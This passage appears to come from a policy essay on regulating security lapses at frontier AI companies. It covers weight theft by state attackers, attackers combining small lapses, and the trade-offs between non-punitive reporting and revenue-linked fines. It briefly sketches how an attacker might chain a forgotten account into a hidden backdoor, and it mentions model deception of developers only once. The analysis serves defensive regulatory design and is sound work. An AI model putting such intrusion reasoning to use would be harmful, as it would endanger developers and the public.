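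This objection is strong for questions such as whether a model can deceive its developer, but much weaker for routine security, because other industries already have rules about closing accounts, installing patches and keeping logs. A regulator could begin with a short list of those duties, but would still have to decide how strict to make them for model weights. A 24-hour deadline that is reasonable for revoking a utility worker's badge may be too slow for closing an account that can copy a frontier model.

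The hardest objection to answer is that a theft of weights is permanent, because an AI company cannot recover every copy of a stolen model. A utility can usually restore power after a blackout, although people may have died in the meantime. Leniency for AI developers is therefore acceptable only if other protections made theft very unlikely throughout the lapse. Denying leniency for any lapse that removed the last barrier would help, but companies and regulators can be wrong about which barriers still worked.

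A capable state attacker could also combine lapses that each look harmless. Suppose a forgotten account, an unpatched server and a gap in monitoring each exist 10% of the time, and an attacker needs all three at once. If they occur independently, they overlap 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. But an attacker might use the forgotten account to install a hidden way back in, then wait for the other two, so the three would no longer have to overlap. The lapses may also coincide more often if the same overworked team is responsible for all three.

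The regulator should therefore look at all the lapses on a system together, including those the company has already fixed. It could also hire specialists to try to break in with the company's permission. Brundage and colleagues note that such testers look for ways to combine small weaknesses, and that a failed attempt does not prove that a real state attacker would fail too.

Finally, the reports could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Holding reports of security lapses would make it even more attractive. The regulator could leave the technical evidence at the company, as in the contractor case, and keep only a short description. Reports of repaired lapses are less dangerous because the company has already closed the account or installed the patch. But an attacker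 could still learn from them that a company often forgets to close contractors' accounts, so the regulator would need strong security of its own.

### The case for no penalties, or for strict ones

Some writers would go further than NERC and separate reporting from punishment. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve the EU's system for AI incidents by borrowing two principles from aviation: keeping reports separate from liability and having an independent body investigate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that European aviation rules combine mandatory reporting with non-punitive treatment of the person who reports, and require identifying details to be removed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites aviation schemes that offer confidentiality and limited immunity.

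A system with no penalties could attract reports of near misses that no rule covers, and engineers would have less reason to hide their mistakes. It would suit a new field where nobody yet knows which small failures matter. However, protecting an engineer who admits a mistake is different from protecting the company that failed to prevent it. Brundage and colleagues note that airlines also lose passengers if people think flying is unsafe. But an AI company might bear only a small part of the damage if somebody stole its model and used it in attacks, so it needs another reason to spend money on prevention.

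Strict penalties would give developers an incentive to comply. Anthropic's plan would tie civil penalties to a company's global revenue and increase them for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). Such penalties would matter more to a large developer than a fixed fine. A $1 million fine is only 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, and paying it might be cheaper than hiring enough security staff.

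However, a strict penalty for every lapse could discourage companies from looking for them, as Arlen argued about strict liability. If the fine for a forgotten account were 1% of revenue, that company would owe $100 million for a mistake its own employee had found and corrected. Kolt and colleagues similarly warned that a duty to disclose safety test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

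If the regulator reserved the same $100 million fine for serious lapses that a company knew about and hid, the company could avoid the fine by reporting them. It would also have little reason to stop checking its accounts, as long as the regulator penalised companies that did not check.
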